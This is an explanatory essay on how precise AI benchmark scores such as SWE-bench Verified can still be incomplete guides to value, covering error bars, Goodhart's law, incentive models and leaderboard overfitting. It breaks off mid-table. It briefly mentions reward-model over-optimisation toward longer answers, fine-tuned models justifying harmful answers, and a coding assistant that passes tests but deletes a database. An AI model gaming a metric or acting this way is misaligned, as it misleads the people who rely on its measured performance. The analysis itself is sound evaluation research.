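# Precise but incomplete: what AI benchmark scores leave out about robustness, explanation and usefulness

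## What a leaderboard score is, and what makes it precise or complete

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their benchmark scores. AI companies put these scores in their launch announcements, and buyers read them. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which benchmark scores had become a routine input to choosing a model. Someone who reads that one system scored 81% and another 80% will usually conclude that the first is better. Whether they are right depends on two properties of the score that are easy to confuse. The first is how much the score would vary by chance if someone measured the same system again. The second is how closely the score relates to what the reader wants from the system.

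### From a bug report to a rank

An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems explains the basic method of benchmarking. Researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, let model builders use the training set however they like, and rank the models on the test set. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2020), Raji, Bender and colleagues added that a dataset with a metric becomes a benchmark only once a research community adopts it as a shared basis for comparison.

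Our example is SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark whose tasks are real faults in real software. To build the original version, *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, the site where many programmers store and discuss their code. They kept accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and altered the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after each human fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. Many of these turned out to be vague or unfair, so 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them, with three developers per task. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the screening removed 68.3%. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from the remainder.

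One task concerns SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that the function kernS crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The AI system receives that report and the code as it was before the fix. It can search the files, run commands and edit the code, and then it submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. A grading program runs tests that the system has not seen. One test checks that kernS now returns the right expression for that input, and others check that what worked before still works. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. There is no partial credit, and the tidiness of the code doesn't count. A system's score is the percentage of tasks it solves, and the leaderboard ranks systems by score.

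A score measures a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds back the results. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench depending on the scaffold. The maintainers of SWE-bench therefore also publish a view in which every model runs in the same bare-bones agent. The answers are hidden only during the run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes how the group cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history so that a model can't look up the human fix. But the fixes have been public for years, and models have trained on some of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as one of the reasons the company stopped reporting the score.

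### Precision

Precision here means how little a score varies by chance when someone measures the same system again. In machine learning, precision can also mean the share of items flagged by a classifier that were flagged correctly, but this report does not use the word in that sense.

One source of chance is the choice of tasks. Nobody cares about these 500 bugs as such, since their owners fixed them long ago. They stand in for a larger pool of similar bugs, and a different 500 from that pool would have produced a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats benchmark questions this way, as random draws from an unseen pool. For tasks that a system either passes or fails, the standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) is

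√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks this comes to √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%.

Now suppose a rival scores 81%. If the two systems faced separate sets of tasks, the standard error on the gap would be about 2.5 points, larger than the error on either score, because both scores are uncertain. In practice they face the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones, so some of the error cancels out, which is why Miller recommends comparing systems task by task. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error on the gap drops to about 1.8 points. A one-point lead, or five bugs out of 500, is only a little over half of that. The lead would have to reach about 3.5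 points to pass the usual 95% test.

The other source of chance is the system's own behaviour. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same system can fix a bug in one run and fail in the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three openly available models in two scaffolds, ten times per configuration, on all 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Setting the sampling randomness to zero did not remove the spread, because small numerical differences remain in how the hardware computes the model's output. In one case, two runs matched word for word through the first 93 tokens (word pieces) of reasoning, then one continued with a plan to search for a class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first searched a single file and the second a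 whole directory, and only the second fixed the bug. At the median noise level in the study, detecting a true one-point gain takes about 36 runs of each system, and a two-point gain about nine.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the 2.2 to 6.0 range came from fairly modest models and that the spread will differ elsewhere, and it advises evaluators to estimate their own. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports standard deviations between 0.87 and 4.00 points for eight set-ups, with the largest on a set of only 100 tasks.

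Repeating each task many times averages out run-to-run luck, but not the luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates performance on a benchmark's exact questions from performance on the wider universe of similar ones. NIST, the US standards agency that published the paper, notes in its summary, *New Report*, that two models can differ significantly on the exact questions but not on the wider universe. A buyer nearly always wants to know about the wider universe. Most benchmark papers give readers no way to judge either kind of difference. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

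The problem remains even at higher scores. According to Agentpedia, Anthropic's system card of June 2026 reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, each averaged over five trials. At 95%, the formula still gives a standard error of about one percentage point for a single run. The half-point gap between the two models amounts to two or three bugs, which is too small a difference to rank them on.

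Adding tasks makes a score more precise. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so quadrupling the benchmark from 500 tasks to 2,000 would halve the error from 1.8 points to 0.9. But if the new tasks resemble the old ones, the score would still measure the same skills. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour, and that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. Two thousand tasks like these would measure a system's skill at small Python repairs very precisely, but they wouldn't show whether it can design a new service or write code that resists attack.

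### Completeness and observability

Completeness is how well the measured quality predicts differences in true value between systems. True value, V, is whatever the person using the score cares about, including the parts that nobody measures. We can write the score as S = Q + e, where Q is the result the system would get over an endless supply of tasks of the same kind and e is luck. A smaller e makes the score more precise, but it doesn't make the score more complete, because it doesn't change how well Q predicts V.

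Security, for example, can be in V but not in Q. Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools and so has an interest in the result, tested 18 models in 2026. In TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, the company describes code that functions almost perfectly but has a vulnerability rate of 38%. Tests that only check whether the code works would pass much of it.

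Completeness has no formula as convenient as Miller's, because nobody has the true values to compare the scores with. Part of V also appears only after a delay. For example, a clumsy patch may cause its owners no trouble until another programmer has to change the same code a year later.

Benchmarks have a real advantage in observability, because anyone can see the result quickly and cheaply. Raji and colleagues trace modern benchmarking partly to Fred Jelinek, a speech researcher at IBM who promoted shared data and automatic scoring. This let researchers check an idea every hour instead of twice a year. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes developers running benchmarks throughout the time they are building a model, to get frequent signals.

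A precise score isn't necessarily observable. A company could build a private benchmark with 10,000 tasks and a tiny standard error, and outsiders would have to take the number on trust. Ganhotra cites the launch of GPT-5.5, when OpenAI reported 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark and disclosed nothing about its contents. Keeping the answers secret is different, and can be useful. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that keeps test data from developers and gives the people who contribute data comparative results for leading models.

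### Three neighbouring terms

Accuracy on a leaderboard often just means the share of right answers. In measurement theory it means closeness to the correct figure, and a score can miss that figure by the same amount every time. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on the screened version. The screened tasks were somewhat easier, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected after removing nearly impossible tasks. Repeating the test on the original set would have kept giving scores near 16%, so error bars would not have revealed the problem.

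Reliability is more ambiguous, because psychologists use the word for something close to precision, while engineers mean that a machine works every time. *NIST benchmark reliability* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the agency, takes the engineers' sense and calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient". Consistency is a clearer name for that sense. It is a property of the system, whereas precision is a property of the score, so an erratic system can have a precise score. One set-up in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% on every one of five attempts.

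Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. It is difficult to establish because, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, nobody can measure an ability such as mathematical reasoning directly, as one can measure height. A valid test can still be incomplete. Even if SWE-bench Verified were a flawless test of small Python repairs, it could be a poor guide for a firm whose engineers spend most of their time on design.

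### Four ways to judge a piece of work

Since precision and completeness are separate, all four combinations exist.

| | Less complete | More complete |
|---|---|---|
| **More precise** | Unit tests on a patch | A proof checker, if truth is all one wants |
| **Less precise** | A careless user poll | Expert review of a patch |

Unit tests are short programs that each check one piece of behaviour. They almost always give the same result when run twice on the same patch, but they miss whatever nobody wrote a test for. An expert reading the patch, such as the maintainer who decides whether to accept it, can notice a security hole or a fix that only hides the symptom, but a second expert may well disagree. Bean and colleagues give some idea of how much experts differ, though their reviewers were classifying research papers, not patches. Pairs of reviewers reached an average agreement of 0.524,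 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding reviewers would make the average more stable, but few leaderboards could afford them.

A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a formal mathematical proof against the rules of logic. Its verdict is precise because it is the same each time, and complete if the only question is whether the theorem is true. For someone who also wants the theorem to be interesting, the verdict is still precise but no longer complete. A careless poll is neither precise nor complete. Suppose a website asks whichever visitors feel like answering whether they enjoy its chatbot. With only a few dozen replies, the result will swing from week to week, and it will also leave out whether the chatbot's advice is any good, since people can enjoy a chatbot that gives them bad advice.

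### The inference from a higher score to a better system

When people cite a leaderboard as evidence of improvement, they are relying on an argument that looks roughly like this:

1. The new system scored higher than the old one.
2. The rise is too large to be chance.
3. The score tracks what we value.
4. So the new system is better in the way we value.

Anyone can check the first premise by looking at the leaderboard. The second is a matter of precision, and the remedies (more tasks, more runs, task-by-task comparison) are known, though evaluators often skip them. Most disputes about benchmarks concern the third. Eriksson and colleagues review about 100 critical studies, and the failure to tell signal from noise is only one of many complaints. The others include skewed datasets, leaked answers, gaming, and tests that don't measure the ability they are named for, all of which bear on whether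 the score tracks anything worth having.

Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganises a team around the model. The 70% may be correct, and a repeat run might land within a point of it. But the director needs success on those 500 public bugs to correlate with success on the company's own bugs, in code the model has never seen.

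The third premise can also be partly true. A thirty-point gap between two systems might reflect a difference in value even if a three-point gap does not, or the scores might rank systems correctly but exaggerate the differences between them. The premise might hold for years and then weaken because developers have started to optimise for the score, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. It can also hold for some readers and not others. Test results cover most of what matters to a hobbyist who wants small scripts repaired, but not most of what matters to a bank that has to answer for the security of its code.

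## Why a more precise score is not a more complete one

If someone knew the true value V of every system on a leaderboard, they could judge the leaderboard by correlating its scores with those values. The square of that correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in value that a straight-line prediction from the scores accounts for. It is the product of two numbers, one for completeness and one for precision, so extra precision can raise it only so far.

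### Splitting the correlation in two

As before, S = Q + e, the measured quality plus luck. Luck has nothing to do with a system's value, so it adds nothing to the covariance between score and value (the degree to which they move together):

Cov(S, V) = Cov(Q, V)

But luck does spread the scores out:

Var(S) = Var(Q) + Var(e)

A squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. If we put in the expressions above, and multiply top and bottom by Var(Q), we get

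corr(S, V)² = [Cov(Q, V)² / (Var(Q) × Var(V))] × [Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(e))]

The left bracket is corr(Q, V)², the benchmark's completeness. The right bracket is what psychologists call reliability, the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences in Q rather than luck. Reliability cannot exceed 1, so the squared correlation cannot exceed the completeness.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A coding benchmark has 500 tasks and a standard error of 1.8 points, and the systems on its leaderboard have a standard deviation of 3.6 points in Q. The reliability is then 3.6² / (3.6² + 1.8²), or 0.80. Suppose the completeness is 0.36. The squared correlation between score and value is 0.36 × 0.80, or about 0.29. If the maintainers add 9,500 tasks of the same kind, the standard error drops to 0.4 points and the reliability rises to 0.99, but the squared correlation rises only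 to about 0.36, and more tasks of that kind cannot raise it above the completeness.

By contrast, an expert might read each system's patches and give an overall grade. Her grades are erratic, with a reliability of only 0.50, but their completeness is 0.81 because she considers security and readability as well as whether the code works.

| Method | Completeness | Reliability | Squared correlation with value |
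|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 tasks | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| One expert | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average of four experts | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The single expert already does better than 10,000 tasks. Four experts do much better if their errors are independent, because averaging reduces noise. But a bias they all share, such as a liking for long comments, makes the score less complete, and averaging wouldn't remove it even with a hundred experts.

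Researchers can't measure V, but they can check how well a benchmark predicts some other measure that is harder to get. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* with "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, at which an AI system's success rate drops below a set level. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the systems and tested it on the rest. Across the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median share of variation explained was 0.62. It was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and negative for SWE-bench Verified, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. These figures are rough (one of the highest, 0.97, rests on about ten systems), and time horizon, which comes from software tasks, isn't true value either. Still, they give some idea of how much benchmarks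 can differ in what they predict.

### Completeness depends on who is being compared

A benchmark's completeness depends on the group of systems it scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses a simple model in which the measure (here Q) equals the goal (V) plus a gap unrelated to V. Completeness is then 1 / (1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the gap divided by the variance of V.

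Suppose completeness is 0.81 across every system released in the past five years, but a buyer is interested only in the current leaders, whose true values are half as spread out. If the gap varies as much as before, ε² quadruples and completeness falls to about 0.52. It falls because the leaders differ less in value but just as much in everything else that affects the score. A buyer can therefore learn rather little about the top three from a study showing that a benchmark tracked usefulness across strong and weak models.

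Completeness can also change because developers respond to the benchmark, and economists had a model of this long before language models existed.

### When a measured task competes with an unmeasured one

In the 1980s and 1990s, people argued over whether American schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model that allows for both outcomes. In it, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. The worker adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more only just makes up for the extra burden.

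Take two tasks, basic skills (measured) and higher-order thinking (not measured). If we set the measurement error in their formula to zero, the best reward rate for basic skills is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the cost of adding effort to the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of adding more effort to that same task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore the amount of unmeasured effort the worker drops for each unit of measured effort added, so the reward should equal the benefit of the measured effort minus the benefit of the unmeasured effort it displaces.

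If both benefits equal 1 and each unit of test preparation displaces half a unit of other teaching, the best reward rate is 0.5. If it displaces a full unit, the best rate is zero, and the school should pay a flat salary. The measure in this example has no error, so a more precise test wouldn't help. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, even though anyone can check the date. Homeowners also want courtesy and attention to detail, which they can't put into a contract. Commercial building contracts often do reward finishing on time, because clients can specify and monitor quality. The argument assumes that people will do some useful work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for most teachers.

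An AI developer can take the teacher's place in this example. She has ten units of effort and puts m units into what a benchmark measures and u units into what it doesn't. The score equals m, but the value is √(m·u), so each part is of little use without the other. With five units on each, the score and the value are both 5. If she moves to nine and one, the score rises to 9 and the value falls to 3.

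The first step in that direction, from five and five to six and four, raises the score by 20% and lowers the value by only 2%, so a developer who checked for harm early on would find almost none. The result also depends on where she starts. Moving from one and nine to five and five raises both the score and the value. The value can also rise as budgets grow, even if the split is lopsided. With twenty units split sixteen and four, the value is 8, up from the original 5, but the score has more than tripled, so it exaggerates the improvement.

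Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the same theory to AI benchmarks. A designer decides how much each test item counts, and a lab then decides where to spend its effort. For a single item, the best weight is

v = xw / (x + rs)

where w is how much society values improvement on the item, x is how easily effort improves it, s is the noise in the result and r is how much the lab dislikes risk. When the noise is zero, the formula reduces to v = w. Precision removes a discount, but somebody still has to work out what the item is worth.

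Most benchmarks average all items equally. Haupt and colleagues used a family of small models to estimate the cost of improving performance on individual items. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, was the cheapest method for half of the items. Pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, was cheapest for only 14%, and the median improvement on those items cost 29 times as much. Equal weights would therefore push a lab towards items where fine-tuning raises performance cheaply, whether or not those items matter. The models were far smaller than today's leading ones, so the exact ratio probably won't hold for larger models.

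### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The usual name for this sort of failure is Goodhart's law. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) explains that the economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after several central banks had set targets for monetary measures that had a stable relationship to inflation. In most cases the relationship then broke down. The popular wording, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

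Thomas and Uminsky also describe what happened when England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff, left patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were seen that quickly.

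These stories involve several different mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four.

In the **regressional** case, picking the top scorer selects partly for value and partly for everything else that raises the score. The winner's value will therefore usually be less impressive than its score, even if nobody has tried to game it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If the goal and the gap are unrelated and both follow normal distributions, a completeness of 0.81 means that a system ten points above average in score (Q) will on average be about eight points above average in value (V). Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every inexact measure has this problem.

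In an extremal failure, a measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not outside it. A wind gauge that reads too low in very strong winds will be a poor guide to storm damage, even if it is accurate on calmer days. On a coding benchmark, solving more tasks might reflect better programming up to a score of 80%. Beyond that, most of the remaining tasks might have faulty tests, and a system could pass them mainly because it had seen the answers in training.

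In the **causal** case, the measure and the goal are correlated for a reason that disappears when someone acts on the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a model that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, the model may learn to reward length, and a chatbot trained against it will then write longer answers that are no more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant give a milder example, in which a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may both rise, but the correlation between them will probably fall because the pupils now differ less in a skill that helped them on both.

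In the adversarial case, another party with its own goals changes its behaviour because of the measure. In the standard (and possibly untrue) story, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people started breeding them. A developer does something similar by running a model on twenty benchmarks and publishing only the best five results.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this list's "adversarial" variant is too broad to be much use, and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second complaint is historically fair, since Goodhart was describing a relationship that collapsed under pressure, and regressional disappointment occurs without any pressure on the developers. The regressional variant is still worth listing because its remedy is different. A reader who knows roughly how incomplete a score is can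 discount the lead, but that won't fix a benchmark whose answers have leaked, because the old relationship between score and value no longer holds.

### Weak, strong and benign forms

How much harm optimisation does depends heavily on how often the gap between goal and measure takes extreme values, that is, on how heavy the gap's tails are. Human height has light tails, since nobody is three times as tall as the average adult, but some people are many thousands of times richer than average, so wealth has heavy tails. A system with an extraordinary score got there through high value, a large gap, or both. If large gaps are much more common than very high values, nearly all extraordinary scores come from the gap.

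El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out what happens to the goal as selection on the measure gets stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the results to cases where the gap and the goal are related, and give the outcomes names:

- In the **benign** form, the correlation between measure and goal fades to zero among the top scorers, but the average value of those top scorers keeps rising towards its maximum.
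- In the **weak** form, the average value of the goal stays below some ceiling that is short of its maximum, no matter how strict the selection gets.
- In the **strong** form, it falls to its minimum.

The benign form occurs when both the goal and the gap follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the gap. The correlation disappears while value rises, because the top scorers are squeezed together near the cut-off, so the small differences between their scores mean little, but as a group they are still better than everyone below.

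Heavier tails make the problem worse. If the goal can only lie between 0 and 1 and the gap has an exponential distribution, the goal improves for a while and then stops improving. If the gap instead follows a power law, which has much heavier tails, the goal improves and then falls back towards the average of systems chosen at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this case strong because further optimisation does harm, although under the later definitions it would only be weak. Their rule of thumb is that, with power-law gaps, a correlation of 0.99 between goal and measure isn't good enough for selecting anything narrower than the top 14%, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

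Tails alone don't determine the outcome. In one case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, the gap tends to be largest where the goal is smallest, and strict selection drives the goal to its minimum. In that case, lighter tails make it fall faster.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a small simulation that shows how hard a bad measure can be to detect. A program recommends content to a user, whose tastes gradually drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure and the true goal are the same formula for user satisfaction, except that the measure underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the correlation between them was 0.8, which most people would consider good. Yet the version that did best on the measure scored only 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the version that did best on the true goal.

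It isn't clear which of these forms describes AI benchmarks. A percentage score can't go above 100, but the gap between score and true value can still be extreme if a system with an ordinary score has a terrible true value, as when a coding assistant passes its tests but occasionally deletes a customer's database. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise a similar possibility, though they call their discussion speculative. If they are right, the danger depends less on the score than on how bad the worst unmeasured outcomes are.

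### When aiming at the score helps

A good objection is that effort spent on the measured part may also improve the unmeasured part, which the ten-unit example ruled out. A model that gets better at following a long mathematical argument may also get better at finding a bug or reading a contract.

If each unit of effort on the measured part also raised the unmeasured part by half a unit, the example would come out differently. Splitting effort five and five would produce m = 5 and u = 7.5, for a value of about 6.1. Splitting it nine and one would produce m = 9 and u = 5.5, for a value of about 7.0. The developer would do best by putting all ten units into the benchmark. Similarly, in the teachers' model, if practice in basic skills makes higher-order thinking easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative, and the best reward for test scores is higher than the benefit of basic skills alone would justify.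 Critics of testing can cite Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper, but it also contains the case for testing. If a single general ability lies behind most of what AI systems do, as some of the evidence on benchmark scores suggests, work on the measured part could normally improve the unmeasured part too.

Experiments on training suggest that both cases are real. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one model on the same mathematics problems in different ways. With reinforcement learning, the model tried the problems itself and was rewarded for correct answers. With supervised fine-tuning, it imitated a stronger model's solutions. Reinforcement learning raised its average on mathematics tests from 27.7 to 53.8, and one of the two supervised versions reached 49.8. But on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and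 answering questions in conversation, reinforcement learning raised the average from 45.7 to 53.2, while that supervised version's average fell to 21.1. The other supervised version fell to 29.0. Someone who saw only the mathematics scores would think that the reinforcement learning model and the first supervised version had improved by similar amounts.

Imitation itself may not be the cause. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, got similarly poor transfer after one pass through the training data, but they continued to eight passes. Performance outside mathematics often dipped and then recovered. By the end, the largest Qwen model they tested had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on coding, from 44.1% to 63.3% on science questions, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on following instructions, although its training examples were all mathematics. A different model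 got worse at following instructions. Safety also declined, because the trained models produced reasoning that justified harmful answers, for example that a request was "for educational purposes". The same training therefore improved some qualities that a mathematics score doesn't measure, but made safety worse.

Ho and colleagues looked at released models too, reasoning that if labs were optimising for the benchmarks they report, models would look more capable on those than on others. They compared nine reported benchmarks with ten unreported ones, all from 2024 or later. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported set, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the rate they estimate, but the difference was not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that recent scores mostly reflect gaming, but the test was limited. The researchers had chosen to focus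 on models that weren't heavily optimised for a particular benchmark, and with so few benchmarks they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Both sets also consist of benchmarks, so a quality that no benchmark measures could have declined without affecting the result.

### What would tell the cases apart

The most direct check is to optimise on one set of tasks and then test on another. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) does this with programs that automatically improve an AI agent's scaffold, introducing the second set only after they have worked on the first. An optimiser that has found real improvements should keep some of its advantage on the new tasks. One optimiser, GEPA, made strong gains on the first set, and a single score taken at that point would have made it look like a success, but it transferred poorly to the second set.

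If the second test contains more Python bugs from similar projects, an improvement that carries over to it shows that the developer didn't merely fit the original 500, which is a claim about Q. To show that the system's true value has risen, the second test has to measure something that the benchmark leaves out and the developers weren't optimising for, such as the results of a security review or the number of patches that maintainers have to rewrite a year later. In the hospital case, the patient survey was informative partly because no hospital had a target for it.

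It also helps to compare benchmark scores with a separate measure of quality over time. Suppose a company's engineers grade a sample of patches from each new model without knowing which model wrote them. If grades and benchmark scores rise together for two years, and then scores keep rising while grades stay flat, the benchmark has probably stopped being a useful target. If both keep rising, the engineers are still getting better patches, even if developers are optimizing for the benchmark.

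A low correlation between score and value among the leading systems doesn't show that optimisation has gone wrong, because the correlation can fall to zero in the benign form as well as in the harmful ones. The forms differ in how the average value of the top scorers changes as the cut-off gets stricter. To measure this, an evaluator would have to grade systems at several score levels, including some that nobody would now consider buying.

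## When a ranking can be trusted although the level cannot

We can read a score of 80% on a bug-fixing benchmark as a level, meaning that the system fixes four out of five bugs of this kind, or as part of a ranking, meaning only that it places above a system that scored 75%. One reading can be wrong while the other is right. For example, an exam that is too easy will exaggerate how much every pupil knows, but it may still put the pupils in the right order.

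The formula S = Q + e left out errors that remain however often someone repeats the test. With those included, it becomes

S = Q + b + d + e

where b is an error that all the systems share, d is an error peculiar to one system, and e is luck. If we subtract one system's score from another's, b disappears, however large it is, but any difference in d remains. An easy exam adds to b, whereas a pupil who has seen the questions in advance has a large d of his own. For a long time, the error that worried machine learning researchers most came from using the same test set again and again.

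### Why reuse should spoil a test set

Suppose a competition has a hidden test set of n examples, and k models take the test. If everyone fixed their models before seeing any scores, a standard result limits the probability that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε:

probability ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

If we test 1,000 models on 4,000 examples, we can be 95% sure that every score is within about 3.6 percentage points of its true value. Testing a million models would widen that margin only to 4.7 points.

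But competitors do look at their scores and use them to build the next model, so each score leaks a little information about the hidden answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how bad this can get with an attack that uses no machine learning. The attacker submits lists of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps the lists that scored above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each question. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random lists, about 500 lists will score above half, and by a rough calculation they will average 50.6%. Their majority vote will score about 61%. On fresh questions it would score 50%, because it is still a random guess. The error grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden answers, which is far faster than when nobody looks at the scores.

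Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what competitors learn from the leaderboard. It works like this:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, say one percentage point.
2. A team submits a model, and the organiser privately computes its score on the hidden set.
3. If the score beats the team's previous best by more than the margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
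4. If it doesn't, the leaderboard shows the previous best again.

A team with a best score of 80% will still see 80% if it submits a model that scores 80.7% or 76%. The displayed score changes only when a model beats it by a one-point margin, so a model that scores 81.4% would raise it to 81%. The attack fails because the attacker can no longer tell which random lists did slightly better than half. With this margin, the displayed score can rise only about a hundred times, so even a team that submits a million models gets few useful replies.

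Ignoring constants, the Ladder's error grows no faster than about (log k / n)^(1/3), and Blum and Hardt prove that no method can do better than (log k / n)^(1/2). The Ladder achieves its bound by tracking only the best model so far, instead of providing an accurate score for every submission. Earlier work had shown that, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard to compute, no efficient method can provide accurate scores for all submissions once there are more than roughly n² of them.

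Choosing the margin in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets it automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new model and the previous best. They tested it on 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a photo-rating competition. The resulting ranking was almost the same as the original, with a few changes in the top ten (sixth and eighth place swapped, for example). Most of the top ten were statistically indistinguishable from the leader anyway.

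*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a way to overfit the Ladder severely when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) argues that something like the Ladder is unavoidable, but calculates that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts a cheating participant holds.

Few of the benchmarks that shaped machine learning used the Ladder. But Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow it without meaning to, by paying attention to a new model only when it clearly beats the previous best.

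### Two checks on the theory

ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories, was the main benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. After a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals on ImageNet by a wide margin in 2012, researchers spent years competing on the same images. They did the same with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. If reusing a test set makes it less reliable, these two should show the effect.

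Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid online workers to pick out 10,000 that showed the right categories. Every model scored lower on the new sets, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%.

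But the order hardly changed. The top ImageNet model moved to third place and the fourth to first, although both scored 72.2% on the new images. AlexNet was 64th on both lists. The new accuracy followed the old one closely along a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model with 80% accuracy on the old images would get about 69% on the new ones, and a model with 70% would get about 57.5%, so the gap between them would grow from ten points to a little over eleven.

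The later models lost slightly less accuracy than the earlier ones. If researchers had mostly been overfitting to the old images, the later models should have lost the most, because they had been tuned the most. Chance couldn't explain the drop either, since 10,000 images give a margin of error of about one point.

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were harder, and they had a way to check. For each photograph they knew what share of the workers had picked it for its category, so they could build three test sets from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels:

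| Average share of workers who picked the image | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
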